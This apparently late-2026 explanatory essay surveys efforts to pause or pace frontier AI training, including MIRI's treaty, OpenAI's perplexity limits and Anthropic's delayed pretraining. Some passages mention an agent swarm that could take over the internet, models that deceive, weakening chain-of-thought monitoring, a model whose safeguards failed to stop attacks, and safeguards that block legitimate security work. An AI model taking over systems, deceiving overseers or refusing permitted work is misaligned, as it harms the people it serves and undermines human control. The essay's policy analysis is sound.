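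None of these restrictions address the danger from a company's own use of its models, which the attack on Hugging Face in July had already demonstrated. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for research, the people an accident could harm have no say and may not know the model exists. Outsiders can still test such a model. AISI examined Mythos Preview when only a few dozen organisations had access, and published its findings. A company that never releases a model has less commercial reason to invite outside testing, so governments may have to require it.

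### The five questions

The companies fully or partly held back deployment but continued to build more capable models. OpenAI also paused some of its training for safety reasons in 2026. In the protein case, the researchers published their findings but restricted the data and code.

Few companies could build a model like Mythos Preview, but there were enough to end its exclusive lead quickly. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's simulated network. Far more people could have repeated the protein study, because the design tools it used were already public.

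Each developer could enforce restrictions on its own model as long as it kept the weights secure. IBBIS has agreements with researchers, and the American government has export controls. None of them could stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on AISI's network lasted 23 days from the announcement. Its lead over open-weight models lasted longer. One of those models completed the network once, 100 days after the announcement, but was still far less capable overall. The restrictions on the protein data have no fixed end.

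While access was restricted, defenders found flaws much faster than they could repair them. The restrictions disadvantaged defenders outside the programme, and the safeguards blocked legitimate requests from security professionals. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked.

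## Attempts to halt or slow frontier AI research, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and politicians have tried to restrict the training of AI models, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still train a more capable one. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for limits too.

### Two public appeals

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers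 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Google said in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a milder measure for the future, an agreement to limit how much the capability of the best models could grow each year. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the largest projects, partly by tracking their computing and energy use. But OpenAI thought the risks of the models of the time were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

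Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he doubts that researchers could have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This is a good objection to pausing for the sake of laboratory research, but a weaker one to pausing so that auditors and legislators could catch up, since they did not need a dangerous model to start work.

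In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter statement. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The biologists of 1974 had also set a condition for lifting their moratorium, but they had named the experiments they wanted to stop. A developer could not tell from the 2025 statement which training runs would violate the prohibition.

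### A treaty that reaches algorithms

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Yudkowsky and Soares are associated, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would begin at about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI has estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

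The coalition would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. At roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, and a smaller hidden cluster would take even longer.

Better algorithms would undo this. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years the job that would have taken a hidden cluster five years would take it about ten weeks. MIRI's researchers therefore want the treaty to prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The first category would probably include more efficient training methods, and the second would include ways to train one model on many small, scattered clusters.

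MIRI's researchers want governments to forbid a kind of mathematics and programming, regardless of who funds it. Few peacetime rules have gone this far. American law on nuclear secrets restricts what people may disclose, and the rules on dangerous viruses mostly restrict what the government will fund. The researchers concede that the political will does not yet exist, and that further progress in AI could make their proposed limits inadequate.

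### A ban in Congress

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes*. Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban AI that improves itself, with criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill had not become law by the end of November.

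A federal law, unlike an open letter, would bind the companies that lead the field. But Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", and nobody can test for that before the model exists. Legislators need a criterion that inspectors can measure in advance. One candidate is the number of operations used in training, and OpenAI has proposed another, perplexity.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

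At the beginning of 2026 Amodei was not asking anyone to slow down. His January essay on the dangers of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to keep racing, because Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless, which is the political version of the argument that science can't be stopped.

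By June, Amodei was dissatisfied with the policies that he and other safety advocates had been promoting, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called them insufficient, though they had felt like all that was possible (Amodei, 2026).

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, calling for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Less than a week later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed course because of recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build the next generation of models, and because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable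 swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He distinguished this pacing from a halt. His plan has three steps: evaluators from outside organisations working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and whatever agreement with authoritarian governments proves possible. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, as did Altman and Musk. Altman also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was receptive. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

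Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He has changed his mind about how fast to build the technology, but he still thinks it should be built.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's September pause was the broader of the two companies' main restraints that autumn. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It does not give the pause's length or quantify the cost.

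Anthropic postponed only the pretraining of its next frontier model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably does what its developers intend. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

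Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better. Anthropic continued some of its research during the delay. A company can design the next model, test training methods on small models and improve existing ones while the main training run is delayed, so the delay may slow Anthropic's progress less than its length suggests.

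### Perplexity as a speed limit

A voluntary pause is easier to defend if rivals stop at the same point, so they need a common measure of progress. Pachocki proposed perplexity as that measure in an essay of 22 November.

Before each token, or fragment of text, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1. Multiplied together these make 1/8, and the cube root of 1/8 is 1/2, so its typical probability for the right token was 1/2. Perplexity is one divided by that number, or 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

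log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on for n tokens. For the three tokens above, the result is 0.69. A perfect predictor would score 0.

The table uses scores and descriptions from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The percentages follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

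| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason productively step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing important new mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

Pachocki thinks advances in this kind of prediction are the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects AI to help find better pretraining methods as early as 2027, perhaps many at once, and doubts that monitoring will improve as quickly. Under his proposal, developers would stay within the first common limit until they reached a milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is his extrapolation about abilities, as Exame points out, not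 the limit he proposes. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set neither a first limit nor a date.

Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on perplexity can account for better algorithms. These let a developer build a better model without using more operations, but if they improve the model's predictions, they also lower its perplexity.

The measure also has serious gaps, several of which Pachocki listed himself. It misses anything a model learns after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that on OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have let OpenAI build all the reasoning models it released between the two. Pachocki has not said how much the other measurements in his proposal would count.

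Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because developers cut text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 bytes of text. One divides it into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, the other into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both total 200, so they predict the text equally well, even though the second model's score looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens, and with permission it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that two companies can compare scores if one lets the other use its test.

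That test consists of OpenAI's own internal code, so most outsiders cannot repeat it. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a company nearing a limit would want a low one. It could lower its score by training its model on less code, and the model could still be just as capable at chemistry.

The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that near this minimum, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A limit would then need to be most precise where the score is hardest to interpret. Choosing a safe limit is also hard because, as Yudkowsky remarked about the graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

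### Two plans published on 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November. Amodei's essay is an outline for American legislation with five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable.
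- Evaluators from outside would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Regulators could block training or use of a model whose capabilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

The waiting period limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. If each generation has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, a year has room for about four, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait leaves room for six, and Anthropic's 14-day version would leave room for 26. Companies now need more than 14 days between major models, so Anthropic's version gives people two weeks to study a new model but hardly limits the pace yet. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the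 14-day wait as a trial that Anthropic is planning, while Freedom Bunker reports that the rule already applies, with an exemption for safety research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay a few hours later. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level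 idea whose details will matter a lot.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies who decides as the main difference between the plans. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among laboratories, names nobody to verify it and sets no penalty for breaking it. Amodei wants a law because he does not think anyone should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Neither plan would stop development outright, but both would require developers to stop at a threshold if they could not meet the safety conditions.

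### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

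Amodei replies that competition can also spread good behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing a perplexity score. But admitting evaluators or publishing a number is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a training run, so these examples do not show that a rival would copy a pause.

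Chinese competition is a bigger problem for Amodei's plan than he acknowledges. He hopes that slowing down might give safety researchers an extra year or two, but he also says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans worked at half their present speed for two years, they would make one year's progress. Chinese developers working at full speed would make two years' progress in that time, enough to erase even a 12-month lead.

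The lead might shrink more slowly in practice, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. They learn from American announcements and have trained models on the answers of American models. Amodei also wants to slow China directly by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and preventing the theft of weights. These measures might preserve the lead, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to regard pacing as a plan for American dominance, as the Global Times did. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but would not limit training.

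Others think the China objection is weaker than Amodei supposes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger and the problem manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would show whether China is his real reason for opposing one. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the danger is as large as Amodei says, democracies alone cannot govern it. It recommends giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations.

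### Watching data centres and watching people

Critics of a halt also say that enforcing one would require intolerable surveillance, as Kurzweil said about giving up whole fields of technology. How much it would require depends on what the rule forbids. Inspectors can find a frontier training run without watching many people, because the data centres are hard to hide. A ban on research into algorithms would require more surveillance, because a researcher can have an idea at home and test it on a few chips. Governments would have to question scientists, read their work or rely on colleagues to report them.

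MIRI's researchers include the second kind of rule because the first would fail without it if algorithms kept improving. A ten-year halt would probably need both kinds, but a halt of a few months could rely on the first alone, since algorithms would improve only a little. The objection about surveillance is therefore much stronger against a long ban than against a short pause.

Evaluators inside companies are a middle way, because they monitor a few organisations that have agreed to be monitored. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that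 a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

The regulator also needs oversight. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. A president might use such a power against a company he disliked. Anthropic seems to share the worry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. In Cimino's version, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Requiring a court's approval makes abuse harder, but it could also delay action against a model that is already dangerous.

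### What accumulates during a pause

A pause in training does not stop chipmakers from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. After an 18-month pause, developers would have 2.8 times as many chips and algorithms 5.2 times as efficient, so their first new training run could be effectively about 15 times as large as their last. They would skip the models in between, in which someone might have noticed a new danger while it was still small.

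These rates are illustrative, but the problem is real and depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At the same rates, Anthropic's six weeks would add only about 23%. Longer pauses need a way to prevent the jump. Governments could restrict new chips as well as training, as MIRI's researchers propose, or lift the limit in steps. Pachocki's idea of successive thresholds takes the second approach. A developer with 15 times the effective computing would still have to stop at each threshold and satisfy its conditions.

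A pause also achieves little if nobody uses it well. Amodei thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from their failures. If he is right, a company can make progress on safety without training larger models. But studying today's models may not show how a much more capable one would behave, and Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models improve.

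### Who gains and who loses

Both companies have reasons to want particular rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing, and Alberto mentions that some read the essay as marketing. Le Pogam argues that rules only the richest laboratories can afford to follow will keep newcomers out. OpenAI proposed a measure it was already using on its own code.

Anthropic's share-offering document is more awkward for Amodei. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in it that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers word such documents to avoid promises that shareholders could sue over, and Anthropic did delay a model soon afterwards. Still, Anthropic made investors a narrower commitment than readers of the essay might have assumed.

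A draft bill Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices in September raised similar doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that it would override important state laws while giving regulators less power than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of the ideas about pacing were too new to put into law. Amodei asked for more in his November essay, writing that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

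A company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good, but they give outsiders a reason to prefer rules that someone other than the company can check. They are also a reason to notice that both companies suggest limits that would let them keep selling their existing models.

Patients may lose the most from a slowdown. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many deaths. That is his own estimate, however, and researchers could still use existing models under a limit on new frontier models. The benefits of waiting are just as uncertain, since they depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety research would reduce that risk.

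A general limit also can't separate the benefits from the dangers. OpenAI says that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity both appeared below a log-perplexity of 0.8. If developers had agreed to stop at that level, they would have prevented some of the hacking but also lost the new mathematical abilities. Biologists can keep working on mirror molecules without creating mirror bacteria, but nobody knows how to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones in the same way when pretraining a general-purpose model.

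### Stopping, slowing and setting conditions

| Measure | What it does to research | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Would have stopped training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Laboratories did not adopt it |
| 2025 statement | Would stop work on superintelligence until two conditions are met | A public appeal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Would stop large training runs and some research on algorithms | A draft |
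| Sanders and Casar's bill | Would ban superintelligence permanently | Not law |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time | Carried out |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | Slows one model by at least six weeks | Due to end in January |
| Amodei's waiting period | Would slow the use of new models to build their successors | A 14-day version at Anthropic; no law |
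| Amodei's other four principles | Would set conditions for training and use | A proposal |
| OpenAI's common limits | Would set conditions at successive thresholds | A proposal without a number |

### The five questions

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training, but only in their own laboratories. Other restraints on AI had not restricted training. Of the measures in the table, only MIRI's draft would expressly restrict research on algorithms everywhere.

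A handful of American companies could train a similar model within months, and some Chinese companies could do so within about a year. So few companies are involved that an agreement is imaginable, but there are enough that one company's restraint would not slow the field much.

Each company could enforce its own pause, but could also end it at any time. Congress could impose a wider pause on American developers, and control over chips gives the American government some influence abroad. As of early December, the government had not used either power to limit training. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Until someone specifies these, the agreement would have no definite terms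 for a company to break.

The pause proposed in 2023 never began. Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks, and OpenAI has given no duration for its September pause.

Both companies say they used the time for safety and security. Anthropic repaired 18,000 flaws, the most concrete result so far. The repairs mainly make its systems harder to break into, and are weaker evidence that its next model will be easier to control. The companies bore the direct cost, but neither has published a figure, and customers may have waited longer for better models.
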